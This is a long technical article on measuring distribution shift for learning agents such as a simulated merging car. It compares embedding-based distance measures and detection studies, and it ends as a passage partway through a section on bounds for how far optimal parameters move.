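# Measuring distribution shift and the policy change it requires

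## What shifts, what adapts, and how the two are compared

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a machine-learning system learned from and the conditions it now meets. A tumour classifier trained on slides from one hospital's scanner undergoes a shift when slides arrive from another make of scanner, and so does a robot arm when somebody raises the table in front of it. For the classifier, the danger is more mistakes. An agent, which is a system that takes a series of actions that affect what happens next, may also have to change its behaviour, and it is not obvious from the size of the shift by how much. Researchers nonetheless often measure the shift and treat the number as a guide to the adaptation needed. How good a guide it is depends on what they measured and what has to change.

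### A car merging into traffic

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) studies a simulated car that has to merge from a slip road into motorway traffic. The traffic switches between regimes that differ in density, in the speed and aggressiveness of the other drivers, and in the noise on the car's sensors.

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states (here the positions and speeds of the car and its neighbours), a set of actions (accelerate, brake, change lane), and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. It also has a reward $r$, which might be positive for progress and strongly negative for a collision, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The car's policy, $\pi(a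 \mid s)$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and usually a neural network computes it. Reinforcement learning is the search, by trial and error, for a policy with a high expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

This model does not change over time. Tomashevskiy lets it change by adding a context, a hidden condition $\kappa$ that determines the current dynamics and rewards, so that $P$ becomes $P_\kappa$. For example, a car that accelerates in the same way from the same position ends up in a different situation if the driver behind closes the gap instead of leaving it open.

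In a related experiment on the merging task, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) used three context labels supplied by the simulator, for traffic density, driver aggressiveness and sensor noise. A car on a real road has no such labels and must infer the context from what has just happened. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes an encoder network that does this by turning a short run of recent transitions (state, action, next state) into an embedding, a vector of typically 8 to 32 numbers. A second network receives the embedding and predicts the next state, so the encoder is trained to include whatever information helps the prediction. Training also penalises differences between embeddings from the same episode (one run of the task),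 which should make the vector reflect the kind of traffic rather than the momentary position of one lorry.

A policy can also take this embedding as input, so its behavior can change while its weights stay the same. For example, a car with such a policy may start to brake earlier when traffic thickens. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) counts this as adaptation, provided the agent uses experience from after the shift. That seems right, since rewards depend on what the car does and not on its weights. We should therefore look for a policy change in the action probabilities.

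### Five places where a shift can start

Wibowo and colleagues wrote their taxonomy because researchers often call a method robust to distribution shift after trying it on only a few particular changes. They start from a single step of interaction. The environment is in state $s$, the agent receives an observation $o$ and takes action $a$, and the environment moves to $s'$ and returns reward $r$. The joint probability of the whole step breaks into five factors:

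$$p(s,o,a,s',r)=p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s').$$

A separate mechanism generates each factor. Under Wibowo and colleagues' definition, a distribution shift occurs only if at least one of these mechanisms changes. The factor $p(s)$ counts as a separate source of shift only at the start of an episode, because every later state comes from the transitions.

| Source of the shift | Factor | An example for the merging car |
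|---|---|---|
| Initial states | $p(s_0)$ | The car starts further down the ramp, with less road left |
| Observations | $p(o \mid s)$ | A knock turns the camera by a few degrees |
| Policy implementation | $p(a \mid s,o)$ | The same network runs at lower numerical precision on a cheaper chip |
| Transitions | $p(s' \mid s,a)$ | Drivers close gaps that they used to leave open |
| Rewards | $p(r \mid s,a,s')$ | The operator starts to penalise hard braking |

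Learning does not count as a shift. As the car improves, it reaches new parts of the road and its data change, but the five mechanisms stay the same. Movement alone is not a shift either. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule. The agent sees something new at every step, but a shift occurs only when someone replaces the rule, for example with one that moves the obstacles two cells per step.

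A change in traffic density can fall into more than one category, depending on what the modeller counts as state. The number of cars on the road when an episode begins seems to be part of the initial state, while the way those cars react to a merging vehicle belongs to the transitions. Tomashevskiy puts the whole traffic regime under transitions.

A more serious difficulty is that two changes can hide each other. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, the agent at first starts on the left in 70% of episodes, and an accurate camera shows it which side it is on. Then the agent starts on the left in only 30% of episodes, and the camera mirrors the picture, so that right looks like left. The agent still observes "left" 70% of the time. Any measure that compares only the observations gives a shift size of zero, although two of the five mechanisms have changed. The agent can discover the change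 only by acting and seeing the picture move the wrong way.

### Before deployment or during operation

A distribution shift can occur between training and deployment, or while the agent is operating. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested the first kind in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*. They trained driving policies on a two-lane road in traffic with headways of 10 to 20 metres, then tested them at six densities, from headways of 20 to 30 metres down to 5 to 10. As traffic grew denser, a plain reinforcement-learning policy maintained its speed, but its safety fell more than that of any other method.

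In Tomashevskiy's adjustment-speed experiments, the traffic regime changes during operation while the agent keeps learning. The regime has a 50% chance of switching at each time step, so it lasts two steps on average. In the context-forecasting design, the context changes less often, only between episodes. A shift between training and deployment can also occur together with shifts during operation, as when a car trained in one city drives in another where the traffic changes by the hour.

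An engineer measuring a shift between training and deployment has time to collect a large sample from each and compare them. During operation, the agent has only its last few transitions from the new conditions. If regimes last two steps on average, any longer window will usually mix several of them.

### Shift size, performance loss and required adaptation

Let $M$ be the old environment, $M'$ the new one, $\pi$ the policy the agent brings with it, and $\pi^*$ the best policy for $M'$.

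Shift size is a distance between $M$ and $M'$, and it is meaningful only for a stated distance measure. The measure might compare camera images, transition probabilities or embeddings, and these can give different results for the same shift.

Performance loss (the technical term is regret) is the return that the old policy forgoes in the new environment:

$$J_{M'}(\pi^*)-J_{M'}(\pi).$$

Required adaptation is the smallest policy change that restores a stated level of performance:

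$$\min_{\pi'} D(\pi,\pi') \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{M'}(\pi')\ge J_{M'}(\pi^*)-\varepsilon,$$

where $D$ compares the action probabilities of two policies and $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall one is willing to accept.

Experimenters often report the drop from the agent's training score, which is easier to obtain than regret but can differ from it a great deal. If traffic becomes so dense that no driver could merge quickly, the car's score falls, but its regret may be zero because no other policy would have done better. The experimental figures that follow are drops from the training score.

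How large a shift looks can be a poor guide to how much it affects a policy's performance. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot pick-and-place policy that was trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations and succeeded about 65% of the time. When a person stood closer to the table than anyone had in the training data, the scene changed considerably but the success rate stayed roughly unchanged. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut the success rate to about 10%.

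Driving has similar cases. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results from the simulator CARLA, estimating training scores from the learning curves. One method, SVEA, scored about 90 in training and 98 under a mild change of weather and lighting. On new road layouts it scored 3.3, about 96% below its training score. Wibowo and colleagues classify both changes as shifts in the initial states, so the source of a shift also doesn't determine how much performance drops.

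Shifts of the same nominal size can have very different effects. In another benchmark that Wibowo and colleagues examined, a simulated running robot received random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 on either its observations or its actions. Observation noise reduced the return by 84% and action noise reduced it by 34%. As they point out, equal standard deviations are not necessarily equally strong disturbances. Any single number for shift size has the same problem.

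Performance loss is also a poor measure of required adaptation. Suppose the car takes the first gap longer than 2.0 seconds, and other drivers become less willing to brake, raising the minimum safe gap to 2.2 seconds. The car will sometimes crash, and its loss may be enormous, but only its decisions about gaps between 2.0 and 2.2 seconds need to change.

In the opposite case, a complete change of policy gains almost nothing. Suppose the car can merge ahead of a lorry for a return of 10.00 or behind it for 9.99, and the two values swap when the lorry speeds up slightly. The best policy changes from always merging ahead to always merging behind, but this raises the return by only 0.01. How much the policy must change depends on the tolerance $\varepsilon$. At 0.01, the old policy is still acceptable. At 0.005, the car must merge behind at least half the time, and at zero it must always do so.

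### Two measurements called representation shift

Much of the work on measuring shifts uses a network's internal representations instead of raw data, and here one name covers two different measurements.

Stacke, Eilertsen and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology*, kept the network fixed and changed its inputs. They trained tumour classifiers on lymph-node slides from one scanner, then measured the shift to slides from two others by comparing activations in the last convolutional layer (the last stage that extracts image features). A simple network's accuracy fell from 88.0% on its own scanner to 51.2% on one of the others. When they randomly varied the colours of the training images, accuracy on that scanner was 80.2%, and the measured shift was also smaller. Since the scanners were the same in both cases, the measure depends on the network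 as well as the images, which makes it more relevant than a comparison of pixels. Across their networks, larger shifts went with lower accuracy, but the relationship was not one-to-one, which they attribute to the layers after the one they measured.

Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, did the reverse by keeping the inputs fixed and comparing two snapshots of one network, taken before and after it learned further tasks. The difference reflects how far training changed the network's internal representations, not a change in the environment, so "representational change" is a safer name for it than "representational shift". Kim and colleagues note that internal features may change and still produce the same output, so they first align the two snapshots as closely as a linear transformation allows and then measure the remaining difference.

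A network's internal activity can change substantially without affecting its behaviour. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained a recurrent network on 18 cognitive tasks in sequence, mixing in stored examples of old tasks to prevent forgetting. Its accuracy stayed at 0.95 or above on almost every task, but its internal activity on a fixed set of test trials drifted until the correlation between the most widely separated snapshots was only 0.59. In a companion experiment on image classifiers, they penalised changes to the old task's representation. The networks stayed accurate on the old task but became worse at learning new ones.

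The two measurements are easy to confuse when an agent keeps learning. Tomashevskiy's safe continual learning design allows the context detector to update while the car drives. If that detector is a learned encoder, the distance between last week's embedding and today's reflects changes in both the traffic and the encoder. To separate them, one has to pass the old data through the new encoder or freeze the encoder.

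### Why measure before the rewards fall

A seemingly simpler approach is to monitor only the rewards. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) presents a statistical test for this. The test needs no model of the environment and works entirely from outside the agent. In the paper's control problems, it was often more powerful than standard tests by orders of magnitude. A reward test also tracks the quantity people care about, so a harmless shift will not trigger it.

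Monitoring rewards cannot give a warning before the damage starts, and for rare disasters it may be slow even then. If a change in traffic raises the car's risk of collision from one merge in a thousand to one in a hundred, the chance that the next 50 merges all pass without a collision is still $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. The rewards will then probably look normal while the car is ten times as likely to collide at each merge, even though its sensors may have detected the denser traffic within seconds. Tomashevskiy likewise notes that policies can become unsafe before their long-run performance visibly falls, and adds that failures tend to cluster just after a change, while the agent is still acting on what it learned earlier.

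Rewards can also take a lot of work to measure. Checking a tumour classifier's accuracy on a new scanner requires expert labels for the new slides, whereas Stacke and colleagues' measure requires none. Measuring a robot's success rate under new lighting takes many physical trials. Majumdar and colleagues predicted the rate without those trials by editing photographs of the robot's workspace to show the new conditions, then computing how far the policy's embeddings of the edited images were from its embeddings of familiar images. Across twelve changed conditions, the predicted success rates differed from the measured rates by an average of 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for another. That is accurate enough to identify the table height as a worse problem than the bystander, which is the opposite of what most people would guess.

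Tomashevskiy tries to act earlier still by comparing the car's current context embedding with a forecast of the embedding ten updates ahead. The distance between them is called "adaptation demand", and the system becomes more cautious when it exceeds an adaptation capacity estimated from earlier shifts that the car recovered from. But adaptation demand measures the size of the shift, not how much the policy must adapt, because the policy is not part of the calculation. A forecast change towards traffic that the car already handles well produces the same demand as an equally large change towards traffic that it cannot handle.

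## Distances between sets of embeddings

Tomashevskiy's adaptation demand compares two single embeddings, but people usually measure the size of a shift by comparing two sets of embeddings. Suppose an engineer freezes the merging car's encoder and feeds it a few thousand moments from the traffic the car trained in, then the same number from the new traffic. This gives two clouds of points in a space of perhaps 32 dimensions. Let $P$ be the distribution the old cloud was sampled from and $Q$ the distribution the new one was sampled from. At least seven measures of the difference between $P$ and $Q$ are in common use, and they can rank the same two shifts in opposite order.

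### Measures that compare two distributions

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over points drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probability densities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\int p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is large when situations that were common in the old traffic, $P$, are rare in the new traffic, $Q$. It equals zero only if the distributions are identical, so in principle it detects any change. But if $Q$ assigns zero probability to something that happened under $P$, the divergence is infinite, whether the new traffic is slightly or completely different. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the value, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is the one to use when the concern is situations the car has never met.

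KL is hard to compute in practice because it requires the densities. Splitting each of 32 coordinates into ten bins gives $10^{32}$ cells, nearly all of them empty in any realistic sample. A common alternative is to fit a Gaussian to each cloud and compare the Gaussians, but this discards everything except means and covariances. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) shows how much this can miss, using the Fréchet distance, a standard score for image generators that also uses only means and covariances. Chen started from random noise and adjusted 512 images until the mean and covariance of their embeddings matched those of real photographs. The images still looked like noise to a person, yet their Fréchet distance from the reference photographs was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for a fresh set of real photographs.

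The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest way to turn one cloud into the other, if moving a point costs as much as the distance it travels:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,\|x-y\|,$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all ways of pairing points from $P$ with points from $Q$. (A variant, $W_2$, uses squared distances.) It also detects any change in principle, and it stays finite when the clouds do not overlap. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for AI-written text, uses it alongside KL for this reason, since texts from different language models may occupy separate regions of the embedding space.

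The weakness of the Wasserstein distance is the number of samples it needs. The distance between a sample of $n$ points and the distribution they came from shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$ in $d$ dimensions (for $d$ above 2). Halving this error takes $2^d$ times as many points, which is 256 times as many in 8 dimensions and over four billion times as many in 32, if the data fill all 32. Two samples of the same traffic can therefore look far apart. Exact computation is also slow, with a running time that grows as the cube of the sample size. *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a common substitute, the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both clouds onto random lines, computes the distance on each line, and averages the results. This needs far fewer samples, but a change along one direction barely shows on most of the lines.

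Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarities. It uses a kernel, a function such as $k(x,y)=\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is near 1 for close points and near 0 for distant ones:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\bar{k}_{PP}+\bar{k}_{QQ}-2\,\bar{k}_{PQ},$$

where $\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average kernel value for two points from $P$, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ the average for two points from $Q$, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ the average for one point from each. If points resemble others from their own cloud more than points from the other cloud, the result is positive. To judge whether a value exceeds what chance would produce, one pools the samples, shuffles the labels "old" and "new" a few hundred times, and recomputes the distance each time.

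With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only for identical distributions, and its sampling error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in any number of dimensions. That sounds like the answer to Wasserstein's problem, but the signal can shrink too. The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines which distances count as close, and the usual choice is the median distance between points. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, derive what happens when $\sigma$ is wide:

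$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx\frac{\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ are the two means. Differences in covariance enter only in terms of order $1/\sigma^4$. So a measure that detects everything with unlimited data may detect little more than a moved average with a realistic amount. MMD also has no direction. As Chen points out, it has the same value if one swaps the two samples, so it cannot tell traffic that has become more varied from traffic that has become less so. For a policy this matters a great deal, because it may already know how to handle the less varied traffic.

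The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic works on one coordinate at a time. It is the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions, that is, between the fractions of old and new points that lie below the same value:

$$D=\sup_x |F_P(x)-F_Q(x)|.$$

For an embedding, one runs the test on every coordinate and requires stronger evidence from each, because more tests mean more false alarms. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of coordinates. The number of samples needed grows much more slowly than the number of coordinates. If a shift moves a normally distributed coordinate by 0.8 standard deviations, the gap is 0.31. A gap of that size is significant at the 5% level with about 40 samples per side when testing one coordinate, and with about 100 when testing 512.

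Testing each coordinate separately misses changes in how the coordinates vary together. Suppose large gaps used to come with slow drivers and now come with fast ones, while the separate distributions of gaps and speeds stay the same. Every KS statistic is then zero, even though a car that takes large gaps without checking speeds is now in danger.

One can also train a classifier to tell old points from new ones and measure its accuracy on points it has not seen. An accuracy of 50% means that it has found no difference. The best accuracy that any classifier could reach is

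$$\tfrac12\big(1+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\big),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event. A real classifier detects only what it manages to learn, and it needs part of the sample for training, which is expensive when there are 50 new observations. Accuracy also saturates. Once the clouds separate completely it stays at 100%, however much further apart they move.

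### Scores for a single input

An agent that has to react within seconds cannot wait for a thousand new observations. It can instead score each one against a stored reference set. The Mahalanobis distance of an embedding $z$ is

$$d_M(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the reference embeddings. It gives the distance from the centre of the old cloud in standard deviations, allowing for correlations. One new input is enough, but the reference set must contain more points than the embedding has dimensions, or $\Sigma$ has no inverse. For 512 dimensions there are 131,328 separate variances and covariances to estimate. The formula also treats the old cloud as a single ellipse. If the old traffic formed two clusters, a point in the empty space halfway between them could get a perfect score of zero.

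Nearest-neighbour cosine distance makes no assumption about shape. It measures the angle between the new embedding and the most similar reference embedding $z_i$:

$$s(z)=\min_i\left(1-\frac{z\cdot z_i}{\|z\|\,\|z_i\|}\right).$$

Majumdar and colleagues used this score for their robot predictions, averaging it over several neighbours to reduce noise. For the policy with a 512-number embedding, they used the five nearest of 3,000 reference images, and the exact size of the reference set mattered little. Predictions for their other policy, whose embedding has about 264,000 numbers, improved with either more neighbours or fewer reference images. In separate robot experiments, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) compared Mahalanobis distance with cosine and straight-line distances to the nearest one, five or ten neighbours, and found Mahalanobis distance the most stable.

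Single-input scores are poor at detecting a change in the mix of familiar inputs. If dense traffic goes from 10% to 60% of the car's driving time, each input may still look familiar. If all inputs move towards the centre of the old embeddings, their Mahalanobis distances fall, so an alarm for high scores will not go off.

### What happens when the embedding changes scale

A one-dimensional embedding might have distribution $P=N(0,1)$ in one set and $Q=N(0.8,1)$ in another, so the means differ by 0.8 and both variances are 1. For Gaussians with equal variance, the KL divergence is the squared difference in means divided by twice the variance, which is $0.64/2=0.32$. The Wasserstein distance is 0.8, because sliding every point by 0.8 turns one distribution into the other with the least movement.

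Multiplying every embedding by ten puts the means 8 apart and makes the variance 100. The KL divergence is then $64/200$, which is still 0.32, but the Wasserstein distance is 8. The table gives the same comparison for all the measures. Its last column lists changes to the embedding that leave each measure unchanged when they apply to both old and new points.

| Measure | Before | After ×10 | Unaltered by |
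|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.32 | 0.32 | Any invertible transformation |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.8 | 8 | Rotation, translation |
| MMD², bandwidth fixed at 1 | 0.117 | 0.021 | Rotation, translation |
| MMD², bandwidth scaled with the data | 0.117 | 0.117 | Rotation, translation, uniform rescaling |
| KS statistic | 0.31 | 0.31 | Any increasing transformation of single coordinates, but not rotation |
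| Best classifier accuracy | 65.5% | 65.5% | Any invertible transformation |
| Mahalanobis distance of the point 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Any invertible linear map, translation |
| Nearest-neighbour cosine distance | 0 | 0 | Rotation, rescaling, but not translation |

With a fixed bandwidth, MMD² falls to less than a fifth of its original value while the Wasserstein distance rises tenfold. The cosine distance stays at zero because it ignores length, and one-dimensional embeddings can otherwise differ only in sign.

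This can happen without any change in the car's behaviour. If the encoder's last layer multiplies its output by ten and the next layer divides its weights by ten, the policy gives every action the same probability as before. Retraining can easily change the scale of an embedding, since nothing in the task fixes it. An alarm set at a Wasserstein distance of 2 would go off for this traffic only after such a change. A threshold in latent units therefore can't be relied on after the encoder is retrained.

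A partial remedy is to divide the distance between the old and new data by the distance between two samples of the old data, so that the scale cancels. *Revisiting Data Auditing* does this with its sliced Wasserstein distance. The ratio still depends on the measure, however. *VIBE* (2025), a benchmark for searching large collections of embeddings, reports the distance between search queries and documents and the distance between two samples of documents. In one of its collections, the first is 44 times the second by sliced Wasserstein distance, 14 times by Fréchet distance, and 95 times by MMD. The ratio also tends to grow with the sample size, because two samples of the same data look more alike as they get larger.

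### Failing Loudly

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many of these tests on the same problems. They used two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and shifted the test images artificially by adding noise, rotating and zooming, making small adversarial changes designed to mislead a classifier, or removing images of one class. They varied the strength of the shift, the share of images affected (10%, 50% or all) and the number of images available for detecting it (10 to 10,000).

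Before testing, they reduced each image to a shorter vector. One method used the output probabilities of a classifier trained on the original images. Another used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, either trained or with its initial random weights. They then ran either a KS test on each coordinate, with the Bonferroni correction, or a single MMD test, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table shows how often some of the combinations detected a shift, averaged over all the artificial shifts.

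| Test and representation | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS on classifier outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing each coordinate separately worked as well as a joint test, which the researchers had not expected. This is probably partly because the Bonferroni correction loses little statistical power, and partly because the shifts they tried, such as noise and rotation, change many coordinates individually. The classifier trained to tell old images from new ones was nearly useless with few images, as one would expect, since it needs half of them for training.

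The averages combine shifts with very different detection rates. With 20 images, KS on classifier outputs detected a shift to only zeros, some of them distorted, in every run. It detected weak noise in only 10% of runs, even with 10,000 images. It detected the removal of images from one class in 7% of runs with 200 images and in 70% with 10,000.

Two of their results concern shifts that did no harm. They trained a classifier on COIL-100, a collection of photographs of objects from all angles, using views from 0 to 175 degrees, and tested it on views from 180 to 355. The tests clearly detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They also found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which are supposed to come from a random split of one collection. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. A detector with enough data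 will find differences like this almost everywhere, and their statistical significance does not indicate whether they matter.

To find out whether a shift was harmful, Rabanser and colleagues took the images that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently classified as new, had them labelled, and checked the original model's accuracy on those alone. This worked with 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than there were images. But they used the distance only to choose which images to label, and the information about harm came from the labels.

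### Which distance detects which shift

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) reproduced the *Failing Loudly* detection rates to within 3 to 5 percentage points on average. They then injected artificial drift into a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. Exact MMD compares every pair of points, which is impossible at that size, so they used an approximation whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of rows. For strong drift, its value correlated at 0.94 with the true size of the change, and it detected 80% of drifted segments with 3% false alarms. The sliced Wasserstein distance did somewhat worse, with a correlation of 0.82 and about 10% false alarms.

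The KS test raised an alarm on every segment, drifted or not, because the table contained columns that acted like identification numbers. These columns differed between the two samples because of how the samples were drawn, and one such column is enough to set off a test that looks for the largest gap. An embedding could have the same problem if one of its coordinates encoded something like the time of day. Neither MMD nor sliced Wasserstein could reliably detect drift that changed fewer than 0.6% of the rows.

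Radzikowski and Modrzejewski tested the effect of the kind of shift directly, using embeddings of music, audio and images. They took two samples from the same collection and changed one of them, either by moving its mean or by rotating it around its mean so that only the correlations changed. They set the size of each change so that the rotated sample was at least as far from the original in Wasserstein distance as the moved one. With 780 points per side, MMD with the usual median bandwidth detected the moved mean in all 20 runs and the rotation in at most 4. MMD can thus reliably detect one change in a driver population and usually miss another that is just as large in Wasserstein distance, depending on the direction of the change.

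More data or a different kernel made the rotation easier to detect. On image embeddings, the same test detected it in every run with 10,000 points per side. On music and audio, a narrower bandwidth detected it with 780, but if the bandwidth was too narrow, the test missed the moved mean. For images, no single Gaussian bandwidth was reliable, but a kernel based on the sum of absolute coordinate differences worked in all 20 runs. An automatic combination of many kernels of both types detected the rotation in at least 90% of runs on every kind of embedding, but took about 16 times as much computation. Using the combination seems sensible when the kind of shift to expect is unknown.

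An agent in operation will rarely have 780 points. With drones in mind, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tried windows of 16, 32 and 64 aerial photographs in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. They trained classifiers on one collection of photographs and then switched to another, which cut a small network's accuracy from 98% to 84%. On that network's features, the Cramér-von Mises test had a high detection rate even with 16 photographs. This test is related to KS, but it adds up the squared gaps between the two cumulative curves instead of taking the largest gap. A test based on Hellinger distance, which measures the overlap between histograms, needed larger windows.

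Single-photograph scores were much weaker. Such scores are usually summarized by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen shifted input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Mahalanobis distance had the best AUROC, at 0.77, and the others ranged from 0.71 to 0.73. At a threshold that caught 95% of the shifted photographs, every score also flagged more than 80% of the familiar ones. A change between two independently collected datasets is large, so 16 photographs may not be enough to detect subtler shifts.

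In *Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning*, Bruin (2025) tracked a recommendation system over eight years of Amazon reviews. Distances between individual vectors, such as Euclidean and Mahalanobis, gave warnings on average 87 days before performance dropped, earlier than Wasserstein distance and MMD, but with more false alarms. In synthetic tests, they also levelled off early, giving similar values for moderate and severe drift. Wasserstein distance and MMD, which compare whole distributions, grew more nearly in proportion to the drift, so they are better for measuring its size.

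### The encoder decides what counts as large

All of these measures depend on what the encoder keeps. Passing two distributions through the same encoder can reduce the KL divergence between them but never increase it. If an encoder discards colour, a change that affects only colour has size zero under every measure above, no matter how many samples are used.

Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared three general-purpose image encoders. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, DINOv2 learned from unlabelled images and is meant to be insensitive to image corruption, and ResNet-50 is an older network whose features contain a lot of information about texture. For each encoder, Bhuyan trained a model of the embeddings of familiar images, which were CIFAR-10 photographs, and scored new images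 by how improbable their embeddings were under that model. This score differs from the distances above, but it is the same for all three encoders, so the differences in AUROC come largely from the encoders.

| Encoder | House numbers | Other classes of object | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| DINOv2 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.98 |

Detection of corrupted images was little better than guessing with DINOv2 and almost perfect with ResNet-50. A dirty lens can therefore count as a large shift or hardly any shift, depending on the encoder. Poor detection could be predicted from familiar data alone. Bhuyan blurred familiar images and added noise to them, then measured how much their scores changed. Ranking the encoders' variants by this change gave exactly the order of their later performance on corrupted images.

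An insensitive encoder is sometimes useful. *Mobi-π* (2025) looks for places where a mobile robot can stand so that its camera view resembles the views in its training data. Of the encoders it tested, DINO features were best at separating familiar from unfamiliar views, and they were robust to changes in scene texture. They provide a good measure if the robot's policy is equally robust to texture. Otherwise, the measured distance will be small even when the change is dangerous. For example, one of the policies that Majumdar and colleagues tested was moderately sensitive to the colour of the table.

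The obvious solution is to use the policy's own encoder, as they did. Its embedding contains what the policy has extracted from the image to choose an action, so a change that barely alters the embedding will usually barely alter the action. A raised table can therefore count as a larger shift than a person standing next to it. Their ranking of twelve changes by predicted harm had a correlation of 0.8 with the measured ranking for one policy and 0.7 for the other. But no image encoder can detect a change that is not in the image, such as heavier objects that look the same.

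The policy's own encoder does not always have an advantage. *Adapting by Analogy* (2025) helps a robot in an unfamiliar scene by retrieving familiar observations that resemble it. Retrieval worked with both the policy's embedding and DINO's when the background was new. Both did badly when the objects were new, and the robot succeeded at a sweeping task only 33% of the time with the policy's embedding and 37% with DINO's.

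*FRAMES-VQA* (2025) measured MMD between sets of questions about images, using a model's embeddings from before and after fine-tuning on the task. The values were almost the same for both, rising from about 20 for familiar data to about 23 for the most distant set. But in the units and with the 1,000 samples used there, the simplest MMD estimate also gives 20 if the kernel treats every point as similar only to itself. The kernel was probably too narrow for that embedding space, in which case the agreement is mostly an artefact and is little evidence that the choice of embeddings hardly matters.

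Even with a suitable encoder, a larger distance does not always mean more harm. *TabMF* (2026) learned embeddings of whole data tables and found a rank correlation above 0.9 between their distances and published drops in accuracy, but on only nine prediction tasks. *Detecting the Machine* found the opposite pattern for detectors trained on text from ChatGPT. Two Qwen models, whose texts had the smallest embedding distances from ChatGPT's, caused the largest drops in the detectors' performance.

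An agent's own policy encoder can also miss shifts that matter, because training gives it no reason to keep information that never affected the right action. Suppose that in the car's training traffic, indicator lights did not help predict what other drivers would do, and its encoder learned to discard them. In a new city, drivers signal before letting someone in, so the car needs to learn to use the lights. This part of the shift may have size zero under the policy's embedding, while a general-purpose encoder might detect it clearly.

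## What can be proved about how far a policy must move

Even if the merging car's encoder keeps everything the car needs and the engineer has enough data to measure the shift precisely, the engineer still has to work out how much the policy must change. Most theorems that relate the distance between environments to this change are upper bounds. They limit how much a shift of a given size can change the best parameters or the return, but the actual change may be much smaller, or zero. For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, there is an exact answer that does not involve the distance between the environments.

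### A bound for supervised learning

In supervised learning, a model with parameters $\theta$ makes predictions, and a loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures its error on a data point $z$. The best parameters for a distribution are those with the lowest average loss. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) bounded how far these parameters move when the data change. They were studying whether repeated retraining converges when predictions affect what they predict. For example, a bank that charges risky applicants more interest makes them more likely to default, so its next batch of data differs from the last.

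The bound assumes that the loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex in the parameters, which means that its slope along any line increases by at least $\gamma$ per unit of distance. (This $\gamma$ is not the discount factor.) It also assumes that the gradient of the loss is $\beta$-Lipschitz in the data, so moving a data point by one unit changes the gradient by at most $\beta$.

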